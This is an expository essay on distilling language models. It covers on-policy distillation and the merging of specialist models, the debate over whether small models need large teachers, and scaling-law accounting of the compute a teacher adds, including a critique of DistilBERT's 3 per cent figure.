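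Thinking Machines Lab reproduced part of the result. Its student started at 60 per cent on AIME 2024 and reached 70 per cent after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The Lab estimated that reaching 70 per cent by output distillation would take nine times as much compute if the teacher's text already existed, and about 30 times as much if the developer had to generate it. Those ratios depend on an extrapolation to 2 million prompts, which the Lab did not test. For reinforcement learning, it used the Qwen team's figures instead of doing its own run. Its teacher was Qwen3-8B, the same size as the student, but it counted the compute as if the teacher had been Qwen3-32B.

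### Merging several specialists into one model

On-policy distillation can also combine abilities from different models. In a small example, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79. The Lab then trained the fine-tuned model on general prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Its instruction-following score recovered to 83 per cent, and its score on company questions rose to 41.

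Several developers did the same thing on a much larger scale in 2026. Reinforcement learning for one skill often makes a model worse at another, so they trained a separate specialist model for each field and then distilled the specialists into one student model. For each prompt, the student learned from the specialist in the prompt's field.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained a model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active for each token. Xiaomi fine-tuned a general model, trained specialists in areas such as programming, search and mathematics, and then used these specialists as teachers for a student model that combined their abilities. The student learned from both the teachers' scores for each token and a reward for correct results.

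| Test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

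Xiaomi states that the method preserves the best teacher's performance in every field, and its results mostly support this. The merged model matched or beat the best teacher on eight of twelve tests and fell less than a point short on two more. But in web research, the student closed only about a third of the gap with the teacher. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before merging, and the merged model was worse than that earlier version.

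DeepSeek had previously trained its models on many kinds of tasks together in one mixed stage of reinforcement learning. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models. Each specialist still went through reinforcement learning in its own field.

DeepSeek also changed how the teacher grades each token, by calculating the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at every position. Scoring only the token that the student wrote takes little compute, but the score depends on which token the student happens to write. In the tea example, it could be +0.51 or −2.30 at the same position. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable. To avoid storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary, DeepSeek kept only the teacher's final hidden state and recalculated the probabilities from it when needed. For the larger V4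 model, this state has 7,168 numbers per token, compared with about 128,000 probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Other developers have used similar methods. Solar Open 2 has twelve specialist teachers of 250 billion parameters each. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding specialists does not increase the compute for scoring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging two models, one trained for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Fu, Huang and colleagues list GLM-5 among the models trained with on-policy distillation or a close variant, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

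These mergers mean we can't conclude that a model learned from a larger one just because it had a teacher. In MiMo's case, the teachers were further-trained versions of the student's own starting model, so distillation moved skills between models of the same size.

### When distillation beats ordinary fine-tuning

Distillation is less useful when the student already has plenty of good examples. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* with Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,000 instructions and responses. They either fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the data or distilled them from a 70-billion-parameter teacher that had trained on the same examples. For distillation, they used Agarwal and colleagues' method, with the student writing half of the text. The scores are averages over five tests of reasoning, science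 and following instructions.

| Student | Fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | Distillation, 10,000 examples | Fine-tuning, 939,000 examples | Distillation, 939,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17.4 | 18.0 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| 3 billion | 26.9 | 29.3 | 40.7 | 40.8 |
| 8 billion | 42.6 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

Distillation helped all three students when they trained on 10,000 examples, but made almost no difference for the two larger ones when they trained on the full dataset. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 5 points, but their detailed results show no average gain above 2.4 points. In a check with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, distillation on the full dataset also gave no benefit. The student scored 51.2 after fine-tuning and 49.2 after distillation.

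The Llama teacher scored 66.4, almost 15 points above the best student, so it was not too weak to help. Liu and colleagues suggest that its answers added little to what the dataset already taught. They tested this by replacing the teacher with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was the same size but had much broader post-training. The 8-billion-parameter student then scored about 4 points higher on the full dataset. This gain makes it unlikely that the student had reached the limit of its size, and shows that a teacher's training can matter even when the teacher's size stays the same.

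Distillation helped the smallest student much more when training data was scarce. On a set of school science questions with about 1,100 training examples, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 26.7 per cent after fine-tuning, close to chance for four-choice questions, and 38.1 per cent after distillation. The 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower after distillation (77.1 per cent) than after fine-tuning (78.0 per cent).

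Liu and colleagues then had large models write and answer 100,000 more questions. They trained the students on this text before distilling them on the original examples. The smallest student reached 70.3 per cent and the largest 85.7. The additional text improved the smallest student's score almost three times as much as distillation on the original examples had.

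## Three answers to whether large models must come first

Every method described so far starts from an already trained teacher. Researchers disagree about whether that teacher is necessary. Some hold that good small models would not exist without larger ones. Others think a large model saves time and money, but that better data and training methods could replace it. A third, intermediate view is that only the first developers to reach an ability need a large model.

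### The large model has to come first

Jeff Dean, arguing from Google's practice, said in a February 2026 interview with Latent Space that new abilities appear first in frontier models, which are too slow and expensive for many uses. Google therefore distils them into its smaller Flash models, which can get "very close to your largest model performance".

The large model is necessary only if the small one is also unable to learn the same things from text alone. Dean came close to claiming this when he said that, with the teacher's probabilities, a developer can make many passes over a very large dataset and get behaviour that "you wouldn't otherwise get with just the hard labels". One reason to expect this is that a model that rereads text with one right token at each position may begin to memorise it, as Hinton and colleagues' speech recogniser probably did when it trained on a little data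 with hard targets.

Dean's evidence is that, for several generations of Google's Gemini models, the new Flash has been as good as the previous Pro, a larger model, or substantially better. But a new Flash also benefits from newer data, a newer architecture and newer post-training, which could account for most of the improvement. To separate these effects from the effect of distillation, Google would have to train the same Flash model without a teacher and compare the two. Outsiders also can't easily tell which model was the teacher for a given Flash, since Dean said that Google has internal models it may never release.

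An interviewer asked who would still need Pro once Flash could do almost everything people wanted. Dean replied that people ask for more as models improve. A year earlier he had used Google's models for simple coding tasks, and he was now giving them much harder ones. The harder requests also show where the models fail, which guides work on the next generation. If he is right, developers need a new large model in every generation.

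Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, makes a different argument, based on training text. In a July 2024 post that Willison (2024) quotes, he started by describing pretraining as wasteful. A model learns to predict whatever is on the web, so it memorises obscure facts and even the hashes of common numbers (strings that a standard formula computes from them). It also learns to reason from some of the text, but the reasoning there is mixed with facts. A worked chemistry problem, for example, shows how to get from one step to the next, but predicting its tokens also requires knowledge of chemistry. A model that learns to reason from such text must therefore absorb many facts too, and that takes parameters.

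If someone rewrote the training text to show reasoning with few incidental facts, a small model would be enough. Karpathy thinks this rewriting needs automated help, so "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He imagines each model helping to produce the training text for the next until a perfect training set exists. Even GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, would be strong by 2024 standards if trained on that set. It might do a little worse on the MMLU knowledge test because it wouldn't recall every chemistry fact.

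Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and its parameters amount to about 0.07 bits per token, according to a calculation from Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview with Karpathy, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. By the same arithmetic, a model with 2.3 billion parameters would have about 0.0025 bits per token. Such a model can store almost nothing of its training text, so the quality of that text matters more.

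In the same interview, Karpathy predicted a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters, which would reason well, know little and look facts up. He suggested that people could have a very productive conversation with such a model in 20 years. He considers most pretraining text garbage and said intelligent models would first have to refine it. He thought the small model would then probably be "distilled from a much better model still" rather than trained directly on the refined text. He also said that almost every small model today is "almost certainly distilled", which is an informed guess and covers only how existing models were made.

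Patel thought a billion parameters was too many. He pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is already much better than the original GPT-4, which he said had over a trillion parameters. Karpathy answered that a model needs some knowledge of its own, because it can't think properly if it has to look everything up.

It is less clear that the rewriting requires a large model. Editing a page is easier than writing it from memory. Karpathy compares the knowledge in a model's parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its prompt to working memory. A mid-sized model with the page in its prompt might therefore do much of the rewriting. The rewritten text also has to be varied, and Karpathy doubts that current models can achieve this. He said that a model asked ten times to reflect on a book chapter gives much the same reflection each time, and that a model trained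 on too much of its own output gets worse. He considers this an open research problem.

Dean and Karpathy differ on what a small model needs from a large one. Dean says it needs the large model's probabilities, while Karpathy's 2024 argument requires only text that a large model has cleaned up. If a developer trained an excellent small model by supervised pretraining on such text, that would be evidence against Dean's claim and for Karpathy's.

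### Cheap models and flagships in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* described Opus 5 as close to Claude Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 is worse at recalling facts and more likely to make them up, which fits Karpathy's account. But prices and test scores don't show whether Opus 5 was distilled from Fable 5, or even whether it is the smaller model, so without the training records the pair is not evidence for distillation.

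A model can also match the score of a newer model that it can't have learned from. In results that Willison quotes on his blog, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Sol was already available when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so it can't have learned from the finished Astra.

The tie also depends on the test, since two models with the same average can score far apart on new kinds of problem. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar puzzle environments, and The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on it, nearly four times Sol's score. In a comment on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

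### The large model is a shortcut

The case for the shortcut view begins with where a teacher's knowledge comes from. A teacher has no source of facts about the world beyond its training data and the feedback it received. Information theory has an exact version of this point, the data processing inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, D everything the teacher learned from, including rewards, and S the text or probabilities it produces. If S depends on W only through D, then

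I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing data can't add information about the world that produced it. Whatever a student could learn about the world from the teacher was already in D, so a developer with D could in principle train the small model on it directly.

Checking the teacher's answers adds information. If a developer runs the programs the teacher writes and keeps the ones that work, the student learns something that was not in the teacher's data. But a developer can do the same with programs that a small model writes.

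The inequality does not measure the work of extracting the information. The number 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, 89 and 97, so naming them adds no information in this sense, but it saves someone the work of finding them. A teacher's worked solutions may help a student in the same way, by making explicit what was only implicit in the data. The inequality therefore supports the claim that developers could replace the teacher, but it does not show how much work that would take.

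Each kind of help from a large model has a possible substitute. A small model could learn the teacher's probability for "mug" from about a thousand occurrences of the sentence. Practice with automatic checking could replace the teacher's demonstrations of how to solve a problem. People could do the rewriting that Karpathy wants from large models, but this would be extremely expensive. At 1,000 words an hour, or roughly 1,300 tokens, a writer would need about 770 million hours to produce a trillion tokens, or some 400,000 years of full-time work. Careful selection of existing text costs much less. The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* reports that Microsoft built its small Phi models on the assumption that data quality matters most, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds a similar view about both real and synthetic data.

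Better algorithms could also help, if developers can find them without large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help disproportionately when there is a lot of compute. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is compute-dependent. Epoch AI estimates its benefit at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, so researchers who had never run large experiments might have underrated it.

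This counts against the claim that good small models could have been developed with little compute, but less against the claim that they could have been developed without large models, because training a small model can use a great deal of compute. By the 6ND rule, training the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took about 10²³ FLOP, excluding its teacher's compute. Developers could have tested compute-dependent ideas on models of that size by training them for longer.

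Another argument for the shortcut view is purely logical, but it proves too much. VibeThinker-3B is a list of 3 billion numbers, and nothing requires those numbers to come from a teacher, but by the same reasoning a developer could write them down by luck. The necessity question sets no limit on resources, but it makes sense only if the answer must be a training method that somebody could carry out. The inequality doesn't supply such a method. It shows that the information is in the data, but not whether a small network can extract it without help.

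Supporters of the shortcut view answer no to the necessity question but can give any answer to the cost question. They can accept that nearly every good small model had a teacher and that using the teacher saved a lot of money.

### A different kind of AI, and the example of the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a much bolder claim about compute, but it concerns a different technology. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never be able to do things like found and run a large company without help, but that some undiscovered learning algorithm will. He guesses that this algorithm could train from scratch to human level on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that language models were using in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new algorithm would need about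 2 × 10²² FLOP. This is less than half of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs to train on a trillion tokens.

In the essay, Byrnes defends the idea behind this figure, though not the figure itself, using the human brain as his example. On his account, the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit into the genome, and evolution changed it fairly little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah.

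He adds that brains don't rely on imitation the way language models do. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on text with no grammar would not start producing grammatical text.

If Byrnes is right, human-level ability does not require huge amounts of training compute, but today's small language models may still have needed teacher models to become as capable as they are. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he credits distillation with most of the fall in the cost of running language models.

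One reply is that evolution was the brain's scaling phase. Karpathy made a version of this point to Patel. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so much of its ability must be built in. That starting point took an enormous number of lives to evolve. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gets a model to a similar starting point by imitating documents from the internet. A human childhood would then be only the last stage of a process that used enormous resources, and the stage that needed the fewest.

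Patel objected that the genome, which he put at 3 gigabytes, is too small for this because it can't specify every connection between brain cells. He concluded that evolution must have passed on a way of learning and very little knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, and said that the genome seems to encode learning algorithms that take over after birth. But he maintained that pretraining does something similar, because a model picks up both facts and ways of solving problems from the web.

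If Patel is right, the genome resembles a training recipe more than a trained model. Evolution then corresponds to the research that finds the recipe, including all the failed experiments. That search was vast, so the brain is poor evidence that anyone could find such a recipe with few resources. But evolution is not a precedent for training large models before small ones, because human ancestors mostly had smaller brains than people have now, and no larger brain had to exist first for a smaller one to copy.

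Ryan Greenblatt, who replied to Byrnes in the comments, expects a scaling phase even if brain-like algorithms replace language models. He thinks developers would first get a crude version working on a huge cluster, perhaps using a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime. He estimates that someone would use such a cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card. He cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and estimates that going from skilled player to far beyond any human took 30 to 300 times more compute.

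Byrnes expects the opposite order. He thinks that once researchers understand the main idea, the rest will take at most about 30 person-years of work, leaving little time when a huge cluster is both useful and necessary. Neither forecast has much evidence, because nobody has built the algorithm. Greenblatt's at least matches what happened with language models, where by his account a simple core idea still took many years of research to develop.

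### Large models are needed once

Greenblatt's forecast for brain-like AI also applies to how abilities spread in general. A new method is inefficient at first, so it works only with a very large training run. As the method improves, smaller developers can get the same result with smaller training runs.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the economics. They write a model's performance p as

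p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer invests in training compute, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls threefold every year. A company with $10 million can afford it after about two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after a little over eight. By then, a leader who still spends $100 million gets what would have cost $1 trillion at the start. The leader therefore reaches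 the next ability first too. Leaders have also been raising their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

Followers catch up if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer improves accuracy much. Diminishing returns can have a similar effect. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that they will bring "meek" models, trained with modest resources, close to the best ones.

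Scaling laws show how this could happen. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is the training compute adjusted for efficiency, and that the leader's C is always 1,000 times the follower's. The leader's removable loss is then about 36 per cent of the follower's. But each hundredfold gain in efficiency halves both losses, and so halves the gap between them. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the use. As Pilz and colleagues point out, a slight advantage can be worth a lot in stock trading or a lawsuit, where the aim is to beat an opponent.

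Their analysis also shows why the fact that large models came first is little proof that they had to. In the basic version, developers have access only to models they train themselves. The company with $10 million reaches the ability after two years because chips and algorithms have improved, and it learns nothing from the leader's model. An outsider would still see a large model with the ability, then a smaller one, then a very small one. Dean's observation that new abilities appear first at the frontier fits this case just as well as his own.

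Followers need the leader's model only if the fall in cost depends on it. Pilz and colleagues drop several assumptions of the basic version, and some of these changes create such a link. Large investors can hire the best researchers and often find better algorithms first, although they now publish much less than before. They also sell access to their models, and some release the parameters publicly. Distillation links the fall in cost to the leader's model more directly.

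This view is mainly about cost. Someone pays for one expensive search, and many later models benefit from it. Under this view, the industry needed a large model to reach the ability when it did, but a later developer doesn't have to train one.

"Once" can mean once for each new ability or once and for all. If every new ability needs its own large model, which is close to Dean's position, small models would stop gaining new abilities soon after developers stopped building larger ones. If Karpathy's staircase ends, developers will eventually build the last large model they need, and the perfect training set will then be enough to train small ones.

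### Where the answers part

The most direct test of the shortcut view's claim about savings is to compare total compute, including the teacher's training. If direct training reaches the student's ability but takes more compute than distillation, the teacher was a shortcut. If direct training levels off below the student's ability however much compute developers add, the result favours Dean's view.

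Dean's argument also implies that a teacher should be stronger than its student, and usually larger. If students gain as much from teachers of their own size, then the benefit comes from the richer training signal, which developers could have had without building a larger model.

Size may also matter during training even without a separate teacher. A developer might train a large network, remove most of it and keep a small one that works nearly as well. If nobody can train that small network from scratch to the same level, the extra parameters were needed for learning, even though the finished model doesn't use them. Neither the information argument nor Pilz and colleagues' model rules this out.

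The strongest evidence for the shortcut view would be a small model that learned to reason well through practice, with a program to check its answers. But it is hard to be sure that a model had no help from large models, because recent web pages contain text they wrote and developers use them to select and grade training data. Karpathy's argument is about this kind of help, so it may still apply to a small model with no official teacher. Training only on text from before large language models existed would remove most of the doubt.

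The answer may also differ from one ability to another. Karpathy would give up factual recall, because a small model can look things up, and he expects small models to match large ones at reasoning. But for someone who wants a model to know obscure facts without a search engine, a small model would not catch up with a large one just by beating it at mathematics, whether or not it learned from a teacher.

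## Whether distillation saves compute once the teacher is counted

Running a teacher alongside a student adds compute to every training token, so distillation saves compute only if the student needs far fewer tokens. If the teacher also has to be trained, the saving must cover the compute for that training too. Earlier results conflicted on whether a teacher helps in pretraining. Distillation had improved several families of models, including Google's Gemma, but Liu et al. (2024) found that it made models less capable. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a large controlled study to find out when distillation is worth the compute.

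### The distillation scaling law

The study's models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities (α = 1 in the mixed loss), at temperature 1. Teacher and student trained on different parts of C4.

A teacher can be good because it is large or because it trained for a long time, and the researchers wanted to separate the two effects. In one set of runs, they trained six teachers, from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter and distilled each into students of many sizes at four compute budgets. In another set, they kept four students fixed and varied how they divided the teacher's compute budget between model size and training text. In a third set, they paired ten teachers with students of five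 sizes, each trained for several lengths of time.

Students of large and small teachers turned out to lie on the same curve once the researchers plotted them against the teacher's loss. A small teacher that had trained for a long time was as useful as a larger one with the same loss, and it was cheaper to run. The teacher therefore enters the fitted law only through its loss:

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(L̃_S × d₁))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

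L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. A perfect copy would have the teacher's loss, so the terms after L_T are a penalty for copying imperfectly. The student has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens. The last bracket has the form of an ordinary scaling law, with fitted constants A′, B′, α′, β′ and γ′, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens.

The two middle factors form a penalty that grows as the teacher improves, making better teachers harder to copy. They compare L_T with L̃_S, the loss the same student would reach through supervised pretraining on the same number of tokens. The constant d₁ is the value of L_T/L̃_S at which the teacher's influence changes, and f₁ sets how gradual the change is. The penalty scales as 1/L_T^(c₀ + c₁) when the teacher is weak compared with the student, and as 1/L_T^c₀ when it is strong. A better teacher lowers the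 first term of the law but raises this penalty, so beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

The law predicted losses to within about 1 per cent, including when Busbridge and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. But at a loss of 2.3, a 1 per cent error is about 0.02, which matters where distillation and supervised pretraining give nearly equal losses.

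### Four ways to count the teacher

With the 2N and 6N rules, the total compute for distilling one student is

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

where N_T is the number of parameters in the teacher and D_T the number of tokens it trained on. The terms are for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count of operations per token, because the 2N rule is inaccurate for small models that read long passages. They then include or leave out each of the teacher's terms, which gives four cases.

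| Teacher compute counted | Situation | Comparison with supervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | The teacher exists and its probabilities are already stored | Distillation wins up to a compute level that grows with student size |
| Running it | The teacher exists but must still process the student's text | The same, with a smaller advantage |
| Training it | The developer trains a teacher and stores its probabilities for reuse | Supervised pretraining wins, and the two draw level at very large budgets |
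| Training and running it | The developer trains a teacher for one student | The same |

The cases with an existing teacher also cover a teacher with so many students that each one's share of its training compute is negligible. In two examples from an appendix to the paper, distilling a student of 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 took about three quarters of the compute that supervised pretraining needed, and distilling one of 10 billion to a loss of 2.2 took about half. The appendix labels these figures as including the teacher's training, but it also finds that supervised pretraining always takes less compute when that training is counted. The figures therefore probably belong to a case with an existing teacher.

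In the preprint, Busbridge and colleagues advised developers who need only one student and have no teacher to use supervised learning instead of distillation. In the ICML conference version, they are slightly more cautious and call supervised learning "generally preferable". They also argue that this result is to be expected, since otherwise training a second model first would beat direct training with the same total compute. The argument is reasonable but not a proof, because supervised pretraining may not make the best use of the compute.

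The best teacher depends on which compute is counted besides the student's own training. If only training the teacher is counted, the teacher should be compute-optimal, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. If only running the teacher is counted, it should be small and heavily overtrained, because every parameter adds to the compute for each token the student is trained on. If both are counted, the best teacher is roughly compute-optimal at small budgets and more overtrained at larger ones, and it ends up only slightly larger than the student. For a student of up to about 3 billion parameters and a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, training the student and running the teacher take about equal shares of the compute, and training the teacher takes much less.

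### Why enough text removes the advantage

A teacher's probabilities are less noisy than single words of text, but they contain the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher in the tea example gives "mug" a probability of 0.10 when the right figure is 0.11. A student trained without a teacher gets closer to 0.11 with more text, because the randomness of individual words averages out, but a student trained only on the teacher's probabilities learns 0.10 however much text is used.

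Busbridge and colleagues saw this happen with students larger than their teachers. At first such a student did better than its teacher, but after enough tokens its loss rose back towards the teacher's. A smaller student's loss eventually approaches the floor that the ordinary scaling law sets for its size, and distillation changes how fast it does so. Larger students take longer to approach their floors, so a teacher remains useful to them up to higher compute budgets.

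With an ideally chosen teacher, the fitted law gives almost the same loss floor for distillation as for supervised pretraining, for students from 100 million to 100 billion parameters. Any other teacher gives a higher floor. This suggests that a model can reach any loss without a teacher that it could reach with one. But the comparison extrapolates to unlimited text from runs of at most 512 billion tokens, and Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that the floors agree only for certain values of the fitted constants.

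The study also measured loss on ordinary web text, so its results show little about reasoning. Most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the MMLU knowledge test. The researchers did not test students trained on text the teacher wrote, though they expect their broader findings to apply there. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the trade-off between teacher and student compute and also limits it to pretraining on existing text. For on-policy distillation, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits separate scaling laws for how much ability passes to the student and how fast.

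### The bill for one student

The teacher's share of the compute can be large. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model from the first section, trained on 1 trillion tokens, had a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3 70B.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
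| Training the teacher | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |

Training the teacher accounts for 97 per cent of the total compute, and training the student for less than 1 per cent. Counting only the student's training leaves out about 134 times as much compute as it includes.

Even if the teacher's own training isn't counted, running the teacher takes a lot of compute. Training the student on 1 trillion tokens and running the teacher on the same text take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, nearly four times as much as supervised pretraining on that text. The same compute would train the student directly on 3.9 trillion tokens, so distillation saves compute only if it produces a better student than that longer training would.

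In general, running the teacher takes N_T/(3N_S) times as much compute as training the student. This ratio is one third when the teacher is the same size as the student, and almost three for this teacher. Meta avoided most of this compute with Llama 4 by training the teacher, Behemoth, and the student, Maverick, on the same text at the same time.

A developer who wanted only this student would not train such a large teacher. With a teacher of 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the total falls to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than half of it for training the teacher. This is still 2.7 times the compute of training the student directly on 1 trillion tokens. Lu and Liu found that teachers weaker than the student can also help, so training a useful teacher might take even less compute.

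### How many students pay for a teacher

If a developer trains the teacher once and distils it into several students, the number of students needed to break even is

n = compute to train the teacher ÷ compute saved per student

The compute saved per student is the compute needed to train the small model directly to the same ability, minus the compute needed to distill it, including running the teacher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training the teacher takes 100 units, training each small model directly takes 40, and distilling it takes 15. Distilling each student saves 25 units, so the savings equal the teacher's training compute at 100 ÷ 25 = 4 students. Both routes then take 160 units in total, and each further student saves another 25.

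Whether distillation saves compute for the 8-billion-parameter student depends on how much direct training it replaces, which only an experiment can show. Suppose that distillation on 1 trillion tokens made the student as good as direct training on 10 trillion would. Direct training would take 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Distillation would save 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP per student, even after counting the compute for running the teacher each time, so it would take 22 students to recover the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter teacher. If the developer ran the teacher once and stored its probabilities for all the students, about 15 would be enough. But if distillation replaced only 3.9 trillion tokens of direct training, running the teacher afresh for each student would use up the whole saving, and no number of students would recover the compute used to train the teacher.

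Most teachers have other uses. A company that trains a flagship model to sell access to it would have paid for the training anyway, so using the model as a teacher adds only the cost of running it. The case with an existing teacher is therefore usually the relevant one for Google, Meta or Alibaba. It also applies to a small developer who downloads a free model, although somebody else paid to train it.

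The same calculation works for post-training. In the Qwen team's comparison, on-policy distillation used at least 16,120 fewer GPU hours than reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter student. If distillation saved that much on each of the six smaller Qwen3 models, the total would be about 97,000 GPU hours. We cannot tell whether this offset the teachers' own post-training without knowing how many GPU hours that took. The savings may not have needed to offset all of it, since the two teachers were also products.

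### The missing teacher in DistilBERT's 3 per cent

Reported savings from distillation usually leave out the teacher's compute. A well-known example is DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the language model that Google published in 2018. In an article in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, the research group Epoch AI repeats a summary saying that DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note to the article that counts of training compute typically cover only the small model.

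*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a student with 66 million parameters, distilled from BERT-base, which has 110 million. On GLUE, a set of nine language tests, the student averaged 77.0 and the teacher 79.5. The gap was wider on the smaller of two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, where the student scored 59.9 and the teacher 69.3.

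The figure of 3 per cent seems to rest on the wrong comparison. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 V100 graphics processors for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU hours. They compare this with RoBERTa, which took a day on 1,024 V100s, or 24,576 GPU hours. The ratio is 2.9 per cent, but DistilBERT's teacher was BERT, and RoBERTa is a later model from another company.

Google trained BERT-base on 16 of its own TPU chips for four days, according to *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), but hours on those chips are not comparable with GPU hours. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gives a better comparison, reporting that Nvidia trained a BERT model on 64 V100s in 79.2 hours, or 5,069 GPU hours. If it was the same version of BERT, DistilBERT took about 14 per cent as many GPU hours as its teacher, and training both took 5,789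 GPU hours, 14 per cent more than training BERT alone.

Both percentages compare the student with its teacher. To test whether distillation saves compute, Sanh and colleagues would have needed to compare the student with a 66-million-parameter model trained directly, which they did not do. They also built the student from every second layer of BERT before training it further. When they started from random parameters instead, the GLUE average fell by 3.7 points, to about 92 per cent of BERT's, a larger drop than when they removed the teacher's probabilities from the loss. Much of the saving in training compute therefore came from copying parameters that Google had already trained, an advantage that pruning shares.

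Distilling DistilBERT was an efficient way to get a smaller BERT, because BERT already existed and was free to download. But DistilBERT is poor evidence that distillation reduces the total compute needed to make a small model, including the compute used to train BERT.

### When text is scarcer than compute

Supervised pretraining beats distillation in the Apple study partly because the student can keep training on new text. Busbridge and colleagues note that their conclusion appears to contradict a 2022 computer vision result by Beyer et al., who found that distillation worked best when training was very long. Busbridge's team is unsure why the results differ, but one difference they list is that Beyer's students trained on a small set of images many times, whereas theirs rarely trained on the same text twice.

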